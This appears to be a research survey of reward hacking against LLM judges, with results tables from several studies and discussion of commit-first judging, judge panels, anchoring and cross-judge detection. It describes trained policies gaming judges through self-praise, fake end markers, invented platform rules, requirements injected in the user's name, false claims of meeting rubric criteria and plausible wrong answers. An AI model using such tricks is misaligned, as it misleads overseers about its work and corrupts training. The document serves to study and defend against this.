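The Llama policy also scored well with a judge that was not used in its training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, which by definition scores 50. The benchmark's two parts are a set of 250 creative-writing requests and a set of 500 hard prompts, including mathematics and software problems. The table shows the benchmark's style-adjusted scores.

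| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, trained with an 8B pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, trained with a 4B single-score judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 27.4 |

Both 8-billion-parameter Llama policies were trained with reasoning judges. GPT-4.1 rated their creative writing above its own, and one of them nearly matched o3 on the hard prompts. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won even more often, scoring 99.2 and 97.2.

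That policy had learned somewhat different tricks. Its answers contained repeated self-praise and many markers suggesting that a text or file had ended. They also contained the made-up requirements mentioned earlier, which GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for the user's. These requirements could also count against the competing answer, which was written without seeing them.

The policy trained with single scores did much worse on the hard prompts than on creative writing, which is consistent with the earlier finding that judges resist cues better when they can check an answer. But the policy trained with pairwise comparisons scored 86.2 on the same hard prompts, so checkable answers don't reliably protect a judge. The two policies were also trained with judges of different sizes, so the pairwise format may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

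On the hard prompts, the benchmark had GPT-4.1 write its own answer before judging the other two. This resembles commit-first judging, but GPT-4.1 already had both answers in its prompt, so they could still influence what it wrote.

Only the Llama policies did this well on the benchmark. The Qwen policies trained the same way did worse, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the starting models.

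### Framing cues and injected instructions

Some of these tricks describe the answer favorably, while others are falsely attributed to someone with the authority to define a good answer. The two kinds should differ in their effect on a judge that has been told the policy wrote the text. Praise could still influence the judge, just as a seller's asking price can influence a buyer who knows its purpose, but an invented platform rule should lose its force.

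| Part of the answer | Effect on the judgment | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Leaves the task undone | Not a cue, since it makes the answer itself worse |
| End marker | Makes later text look as if it came from outside the answer | Injected instruction |
| Self-praise | Supplies a verdict and a favorable description | Anchor and framing cue |
| Invented rule | Replaces the user's request with a different standard | Injected instruction, with some framing of the task as forbidden |
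| Added requirements | Adds demands in the user's name | Injected instruction |

Because the self-praise follows an end marker, it could look like an earlier reviewer's verdict instead of part of the answer. The researchers planted random prior scores in the record that a judge receives. A policy can't change that record, but it can write text that looks like part of it. The praise then works as an anchor with a false source, and a judge might give it more weight than ordinary boasting.

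### Claims of having met the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a small policy for reinforcement learning with rubrics, and found policies using a simpler trick. In both methods, a larger teacher model has access to the rubric for each question, but the policy doesn't.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the policy learns to reproduce them.
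- In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's.

After either warm start, the policy went through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B judged its answers, marking each rubric criterion as met or unmet.

On a set of science questions, the fine-tuned policy increasingly wrote about its answers instead of supplying them. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, labeled every section, met the criteria and written at least 7,000 words. The judge gave this answer full marks. The length claim was almost certainly false, because the judge's input was limited to 8,192 tokens and 7,000 English words normally need more than that. The policy that had started with distillation gave formulas for the same question and scored 0.648 out of 1.

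To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues searched the answers from step 600 for references to the rubric and for claims about correctness, structure or length. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion.

| | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
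| Average score at first | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The search flagged 3,082 of the fine-tuned policy's 4,096 answers. The other answers kept their scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 points on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks. A program also removed credit when a quotation was missing or was only a heading, but this accounted for less than 0.02 of the drop in the overall average. Nearly all of the drop came from the same model reading the same answers under different instructions.

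The claims may have been worth less than 0.57 points, because the new instructions also demanded evidence for every content criterion, which could have lowered the score of a vague answer that made no claims about itself. The distilled policy's score barely changed, but that isn't a good check because only 1.7% of its answers were regraded. A more direct test would delete the claims and score the shortened answers with the original prompt.

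Another comparison in the same paper found a much smaller difference between the warm starts. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in a separate test set under similarly strict instructions. The policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.815 after fine-tuning and 0.829 after distillation, while the one with 3 billion averaged 0.682 and 0.735. The two comparisons used different judges and different answers, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Distillation scored better in both, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

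It's also unclear whether the training judge reasoned. It was prompted to return only a list of true-or-false verdicts, without explanations, and its output was limited to 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't say whether Qwen3-32B's optional thinking mode was on, but the limit would have left little room for it. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to make self-assessment claims under a rubric judge, but not that it would do so under a judge that reasons at length.

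The regrading worked much better than the prompt changes that Liu and colleagues tried. One possible reason is that a judge can check a claim that an answer includes a derivation by looking for the derivation, but nothing in the answer shows whether an invented platform rule exists.

### Where the claims came from

The fine-tuning answers may have introduced the claims that training later reinforced. The teacher wrote those answers under instructions that listed the criteria and told it to maximize its score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the answers included claims of compliance alongside the real content. The policy would have learned to imitate both, and reinforcement learning could then have favored the claims because they earned credit with less work. Distillation uses the same kind of teacher but never trains the policy to reproduce the teacher's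 complete answers, which may be why fewer claims carried over.

If this is right, removing the instruction to maximize the score should remove the claims. In a separate run, the researchers asked the teacher only to write a complete answer using the rubric. The fine-tuned policy instead learned to write outlines telling the reader what an answer should contain. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it called for an explanation and a numerical example but gave neither, and the judge awarded it 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for detecting long lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

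An outline earns credit because the judge accepts a mention of the required content in place of the content itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in judges that accept an answer for being on the right topic. An outline isn't a self-assessment claim, since it makes no claim about its own quality. The ordinary-error view still explains both runs well. In each, the judge credited text that named a criterion without meeting it, and the policy's initial tendencies determined the form of that text.

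These tricks can also leave little training signal. At step 600 of the first run, 41.2% of the questions had all eight of the fine-tuned policy's answers receive full marks. On those questions, the rubric scores gave the policy no incentive to write a real derivation rather than claim that one exists.

### Adding a bonus for self-praise

Wang and colleagues tested self-praise more directly by rewarding it. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the two judges described earlier, one for the ordinary score and one for the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on each of four features: self-praise, particular words, a polite closing tone and a fixed layout. They did this on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the bonus added 0.5 to an ordinary score between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the judges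 reasoned before scoring.

They used two criteria to date the onset of reward hacking. The bonus had to raise the average reward by a minimum amount, set between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that roughly a fifth of the answers earned it. The feature also had to appear in a minimum share of the answers with high total rewards, set between 15% and 30%. They tried twelve combinations of these thresholds and used the most common onset step.

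| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 |

No reward hacking appeared in the two remaining runs, which rewarded a polite tone on instructions and a fixed layout on medical questions. Wang and colleagues think the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available. A policy can therefore fail to find a large bias in its judge, at least within one training run.

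Self-praise took the longest to emerge on both datasets, and the last column suggests why. Early in training, good answers often contained the rewarded words or the polite tone, so training that favored good answers also made these features more common. Self-praise, with ratios well below 1, appeared more often in poor answers, so favoring good answers discouraged it until the bonus outweighed this effect.

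The pattern fits all six runs fairly well, but six is a small sample. The odds ratio doesn't measure how often the policy produced a feature at the start, which could matter just as much. The ratio also depends on how many steps are counted: for the layout feature, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset less than one might expect, from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on medical questions and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout feature. This roughly matches the earlier GRPO examples. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the bonus for self-praise or try one below 0.3. The persuasive sentences that Hwang and colleagues planted had a far smaller effect on scores than these bonuses, typically about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

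Once the policy had found a feature, its use of that feature usually grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time and the particular words every time. So although the policy was slow to discover self-praise, it could repeat it easily.

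The policies that learned self-praise also got worse at their tasks. The one trained on instructions scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 42.8 and 47.4. On Arena-Hard, however, the first policy scored 10.5, slightly more than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has similar preferences.

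These runs meet all the conditions for a learned cue, but partly by design, because the bonus guaranteed that self-praise would raise the score whatever the quality of the answer. The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit such a bias over several hundred steps, but not that ordinary judges have a bias large enough for a policy to learn. It also shows that a short run can mislead. These policies would have seemed free of self-praise at step 400. Similarly, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reference scores rose sharply only after step 700.

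### Earlier reports and optimization without training

Wang and colleagues cite several earlier reports, starting in 2025, of systems that learned self-praise, flattery or excessive length from a judge's scores. One of these, *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), is especially relevant because its reward models reason about the answers they score. It reports that models trained on images and text learned to praise themselves, and got high scores for it, when they were deliberately overfitted to those rewards. The praise also misled benchmarks that use a similar kind of judge. Because the test pushed optimization further than normal training would, it shows that this can happen with a reasoning judge but not how often it does.

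A system can also learn a judge's preferences without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a contract-review agent and kept the versions that scored well. A judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it gave extra weight to certain keywords. The program began wrapping every explanation in a standard opening full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding real problems didn't change. These test sets had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the change is large and the rewritten instructions make its cause clear.

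Chance also affects what a policy learns. Zhou's replication with a Gemma policy used five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three of them, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A single run in which no cue appears is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe.

None of these papers reports a policy that learned to give its own answer a numerical score, which would be the closest parallel to the numbers in the sentencing experiments. The claim to have written 7,000 words is a false statement about the answer's length, not a grade. Policies may rarely grade their own answers, which would leave training little to reinforce. A grade also doesn't help much with a rubric that checks for particular content, whereas a claim that the content is present might. Self-assigned scores might help more when the judge gives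 an overall grade, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but the Llama policy in that experiment learned to invent rules and praise its refusals instead.

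## Whether anchoring on the shown answer is the cause

Zhou's policies raised their scores with answers that were wrong but looked right, whereas most of the policies in the previous section did so by writing about their answers. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which a judge that has read an answer leans toward accepting it, even if it could solve the problem itself. Zhou's experiments are the best support for anchoring so far, but they also changed how much the judge could reason, and a more ordinary explanation fits much of the same evidence.

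### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with single-number answers, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model acted as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged them. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. A program checked the final numbers against an answer key that the model never saw.

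The share of answers that a judge accepts depends on the policy's accuracy a, the share t of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate), and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts (its false-positive rate):

share accepted = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, the 4B model answered 20.9% of the test questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, which gives

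0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers on average over three runs, but only 20% were correct. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, f rose to 90.6%. A user could learn little from the judge's approval even before training, when 28% of accepted answers were correct compared with 21% of all answers, and almost nothing afterward.

Because one model played both roles, the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge the new answers. It accepted 89% of the 4B policy's wrong answers, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were also shorter on average. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same.

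That gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. Less accurate policies therefore have more room to exploit a judge. The limit for the 4B policy was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5.

The policy's accuracy was this low because Zhou turned off its thinking mode and required an output format that put the final number before the working. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the 4B policy got 84% right on a related set of problems and the gap was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. Low accuracy also occurs without such restrictions. When a 1.7B model wrote code with its thinking mode on, about 30% of its programs passed their tests, and the model's own acceptance rate was 27.5 points higher than that before any optimization.

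### Why a panel of judges did not help

Zhou then had other judges score the 4B policy's answers. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
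| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Independent judges with these error rates would all accept the same wrong answer 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the time. The actual figure was 55%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones. If half of the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Two independent judges with that acceptance rate would both accept 25% of the wrong answers, but the share that these two both accept is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that share rises to 81%.

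Zhou proves that this problem affects any way of combining verdicts in which an extra approval never counts against an answer, including majority votes and unanimity. The proof assumes that plausibility drives every verdict, so it wouldn't cover a panel with a member that checks the arithmetic.

Shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. Even independent judges would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, and the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

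### The ceiling for a judge that works independently

Now suppose a judge solves each problem without using the shown answer and accepts that answer only if the two match exactly. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing an answer, so Zhou puts its ceiling at 7%. Even if all of its errors fell on problems that the policy also got wrong, the ceiling would be only about 10%.

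When Zhou showed the judge the policy's answers and told it to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The excess (Δ = 0.649) is Zhou's main evidence for anchoring. By Zhou's calculation, an excess of Δ implies that the judge's own answer contains at least 2Δ² nats of information about the shown answer, which here is 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits).

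The excess shows that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently and accepting only solutions that matched its own answers, but not that it produced its own answers and the shown answers distorted them. A judge that ignored the instruction and approved any solution that looked sensible would also exceed the ceiling. Zhou partly acknowledges this by making the information estimate conditional on the judge following the procedure.

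### Making the judge write its own answer

In the commit-first test, Zhou left the policy's answer in the prompt but required the judge to write "My answer:" and a number before comparing the two. The shown answer counted as accepted only if it matched the judge's number. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The test used 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer accepted. A Llama judge accepted 3.5% of wrong answers under the same procedure.

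Hiding the policy's answer, which Zhou calls blind solving, worked about as well. On all 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used blind solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen to 89%. The new reward stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics still stayed flat.

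In three of the five Gemma runs, where Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%. The share of answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to at least 40%. The Gemma policy may therefore have gained acceptance partly through longer answers, unlike the Qwen policy, whose convincing errors were short. When Qwen3-4B supplied the reward as a blind solver, acceptance matched accuracy almost exactly in all three runs that Zhou tried.

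These comparisons changed more than the order of the judge's steps. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its output format put the score before the explanation. If the instruction to solve the problem left that format in place, the judge had to give its score before it could write out a solution. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could use up to 2,048 tokens.

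Qwen3-4B needs room to calculate. It solved 93% of the problems as a blind solver, but as a policy with its thinking mode off, it solved only about 31% of the 128 questions used for the commit-first test. At that accuracy, failure to solve the problems could by itself explain a false-positive rate of up to around 70%, so a rate of 71.9% would be weak evidence of anchoring. Commit-first judging may have worked mainly by giving the judge a chance to calculate.

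Zhou's experiment with code is a better comparison because the ordinary judge could write up to 12,288 tokens. A 1.7B policy wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the system chose one that the judge accepted. With an 8B judge, the acceptance rate of the chosen programs was 37.8 points higher than the share that passed their tests. Commit-first judging reduced this gap to 22.7 points, a much smaller improvement than its near-total success on arithmetic. The smaller effect may come from the larger allowance for reasoning, or it may arise because two correct programs can look different, so a judge can't just check whether they match.

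Matching is harder still for essays and advice, where a judge can't write down a single correct answer in advance. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. The strongest results for commit-first judging therefore come from tasks where a developer could often use an answer key instead.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

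Committing to its own solution first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. In the code experiment, commit-first judging raised a 1.7B judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same problem with a much stronger judge. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two best-scoring ones seeded the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. Each condition had two runs of 96 programs each.

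| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's solution accepted malformed input. One commit-first run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. Gozel describes the judge's answer as a new target, since a policy can now score well by reproducing the judge's mistake.

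The interval task casts doubt on anchoring as the explanation. The winning program under the ordinary judge merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. But when Gozel had the judge solve the task three times, it succeeded only once, and its own code contained variants of the same misconception. The judge may therefore have approved the bug because it already misunderstood the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the task all three times. When it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

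The commit-first success on this task may also have been partly luck, because the recorded solution the judge committed to was correct.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple model of a judge that does not anchor. In the model, the judge privately solves the problem and accepts answers that match its own. If it solves a share c of problems with k possible answers each, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, its false-positive rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1). A judge that gets 70% of four-option questions right would accept 10% of wrong answers.

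If the judge and policy always made the same mistakes, that figure would rise to 30%, which is Zhou's ceiling for such a judge. Training pushes toward this worst case, because a wrong answer earns a reward only when it matches the judge's. Similar models are especially likely to share mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking solutions helps less as the solver's and checker's answers become more alike, and that models gain little from checking their own work. Zhou notes that how well blind solving protects the judge depends on the judge and policy making largely independent mistakes.

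### Judges that answer only yes or no

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies against judges that wrote out no reasoning. Each judge read a GSM8K problem and a solution, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". The study tested 12 policy-judge pairs, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 8 billion.

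The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which answered 33% of held-out problems correctly before training. The second column gives each judge's initial AUC, the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
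|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Policies fooled the less accurate judges more. Across all 12 pairings, a judge's AUC had a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) with the share of its remaining room for error that the policy came to exploit. The true uncertainty is larger, because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Wang also couldn't fully separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy.

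No pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than four points. In a control that rewarded correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges at least partly caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards.

The accepted wrong answers resembled Zhou's. Of 220 that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In one arithmetic slip, the solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. The untrained policy already wrote fluent wrong solutions, and the judges accepted some of them, so training could work by making the accepted ones more common.

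One change looked more like a learned framing cue. Under the 3B Llama judge, the 1.5B policy stopped marking its final answer in the required way and began writing "The answer is," a phrase common in Llama's own output. Wrong answers in the new format fooled the judge more often than those in the old one (95% compared with 81%). Wang made this comparison after the fact and in a single run, so the evidence is tentative.

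These judges didn't write out any calculation that a shown answer could distort, but the policies still learned to fool them with ordinary mistakes. So this kind of reward hacking doesn't require anchored reasoning. Wang didn't test judges that reason or that commit to an answer first, so its results don't establish whether anchoring adds to the problem when a judge does write out its work. Wang also found less overlap between judges' blind spots than Zhou did. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama 3B, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges only partly fooled it.

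### Inflated scores under a rubric

Rubric scores can rise for reasons even less related to anchoring. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen policy on medical and science questions with one of two judges, GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Both judges had to write an explanation before marking each criterion as met or unmet. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same criteria.

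The training judge's mistakes were measured by taking the criteria it had just begun to mark as met and calculating the share, weighted by importance, that all three reference judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The flat results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that the rise under GPT-4o-mini isn't mainly due to policies meeting the easy criteria first and leaving only doubtful cases for later, though that might cause some increase. Results on a separate medical benchmark also suggest this. Under GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while under gpt-oss-120b it kept nearly all of its improvement.

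The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria split fairly evenly among the three kinds of mistake described earlier. Judges accepted part of a requirement in 36% of cases, read something unstated into the answer in 35% and accepted a loosely related point in 29%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. If the policy had discovered a special cue, a particular kind of mistake would probably have become more common. However, these categories are broad, and anchoring could contribute to any of them. A judge looking for support for a criterion might well find it in a sentence that only hints at the required point.

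Gaps in the rubric caused a separate problem. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward including something carried about 90% of the rubric weight, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

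Commit-first judging wouldn't fix this, because even a judge with an excellent answer of its own would still have to apply the same rubric.

### Whether "anchoring" is the right word

An anchor can affect people's judgments even when it carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recounts Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which people saw a wheel of fortune land on a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

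The answer a judge is scoring is relevant to the score by definition. The working shown in the answer is also evidence, since a careful solution is more likely to be right than a careless one. A judge that can't solve the problem should therefore treat a clean solution as more likely to be right. Its error is to keep doing so after training has taught the policy to write clean solutions whether or not they are right.

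The kind of judgment also differs. People in the wheel experiment gave estimates that shifted, whereas an ordinary judge only accepts or rejects. The closest equivalent to an estimate is the answer the judge works out for itself, which should drift toward the policy's wrong number if the shown answer anchors the judge. Zhou's commit-first test can check this, because the policy's answer was in the prompt while the judge wrote its own. The judge's answer was still correct 97% of the time, so the wrong answers in the prompt hardly affected its calculation.

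This is evidence against anchoring in the strict sense, at least on problems that the judge finds easy. A simpler reading is that the judge could solve the problems but did so only when the procedure required it, and otherwise approved any answer that looked right. Shared mistakes alone can't explain the ordinary verdicts either. Gemma accepted 92% of a Qwen policy's wrong answers, and two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number that often. Selective accessibility could still play a part if asking "Is this right?" leads the judge to search for support for the shown answer and asking for its own answer does not.

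There is some evidence that a shown solution can affect a new calculation. *S²R* (2025) compared two ways for a model to check a solution: solving the problem again and confirming the result from another angle. Solving again was more accurate overall but leaned toward calling answers correct, which the paper tentatively attributes to the influence of the earlier solution. However, the same leaning could arise if the model repeats its own mistake when it solves the problem again.

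Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges questions about images and kept each proposed answer fixed while changing the explanation that came with it. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. A plain justification lowered this by 12.7 points, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when given explanations, and their average ability to tell right from wrong didn't clearly change.

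The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. So a persuasive explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer even when the judge can answer the question correctly without it. But every condition showed the same answer, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of showing the answer alone.

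Cai and colleagues also told judges to answer the question before judging. The judges then rejected wrong answers only 13% more often in relative terms, a far smaller gain than commit-first judging achieved in Zhou's arithmetic test. Cai's judges could give any verdict after answering, but Zhou's procedure accepted an answer only if it matched the judge's own. Some of the benefit of commit-first judging may therefore come from the matching rule, in addition to any change in how the judge thinks.

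### An experiment that could separate the two

To separate anchoring from plausibility, an experimenter could vary the shown number independently of the argument for it. The judge would need to be allowed the same amount of reasoning in every condition. It would read the material in the table, write its own answer to the problem, and then, if an answer was shown, decide whether to accept it.

| What the judge reads first | If anchoring is the cause | If plausibility is the cause |
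|---|---|---|
| A wrong number labeled as random | The judge's own answer moves toward the number | No effect |
| A wrong answer without working | The judge's own answer moves toward the shown one | Little effect on either the judge's answer or its verdict |
| The same wrong answer with convincing working | The judge's own answer moves about as far as without the working | The judge's own answer stays correct, but it often accepts the shown one |
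| The same wrong answer with careless working | The judge's own answer still moves toward the shown one | The judge rejects the shown answer more often |

The first row most closely matches the German dice experiments, and there the judge's own answers matter more than its verdicts. Changing the wrong number from 31 to 51, for example, would show whether the judge's errors shift with that number or whether the judge just makes more mistakes when it has more to read.

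A second comparison could isolate the effect of the matching rule. In both versions, the judge would write its own answer first. Then either the judge would decide whether to accept the shown answer, or a program would accept it only if it matched the judge's. If the judge often writes the correct number and then accepts a wrong one, the error comes after the calculation, and a program that compares the answers would help more than further reasoning.

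The problems should range from ones that the judge nearly always solves to ones where it is unsure. Owusu and Feldman found that confident models moved their answers less toward irrelevant numbers, so the easy arithmetic in Zhou's experiment may have hidden an effect that would appear on harder questions. The experimenter should also include wrong answers from a policy trained against the same judge, because an error planted by a researcher may be much easier to spot than one that survived hundreds of rounds of selection.

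## How learned cues are detected

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could count errors against an answer key or measure a bias of known size. A developer who trains a policy on essays or medical advice can do neither, and doesn't know in advance which cue to look for. The developer has to detect learned cues from the scores, the answers and any reasoning the judge wrote before scoring.

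### Scoring the same answers with a second judge

One check is to have a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers as the training judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used this protocol for policies trained with rubrics:

1. Set aside questions, with their own rubrics, that play no part in training.
2. Every 20 training steps, have the current policy answer them.
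3. Have both judges mark every criterion for every answer.
4. Track each judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts.

The training judge was GPT-4o mini. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much, which made it affordable for periodic checks but too expensive for scoring every training answer.

When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained on medical questions, the training judge's score and the reference score rose together until about step 240. The reference score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

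When GPT-4o mini and Claude disagreed, GPT-4o mini's verdict nearly always favored the policy. At step 600, GPT-4o mini accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted medical criteria, and Claude rejected nearly half of those. In only 2.5% of cases, Claude accepted a criterion that GPT-4o mini had rejected.

The size of the gap between the two scores means little by itself, because a stricter judge gives lower scores from the start. Yang and colleagues instead look for the point where one score starts to fall while the other rises, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause.

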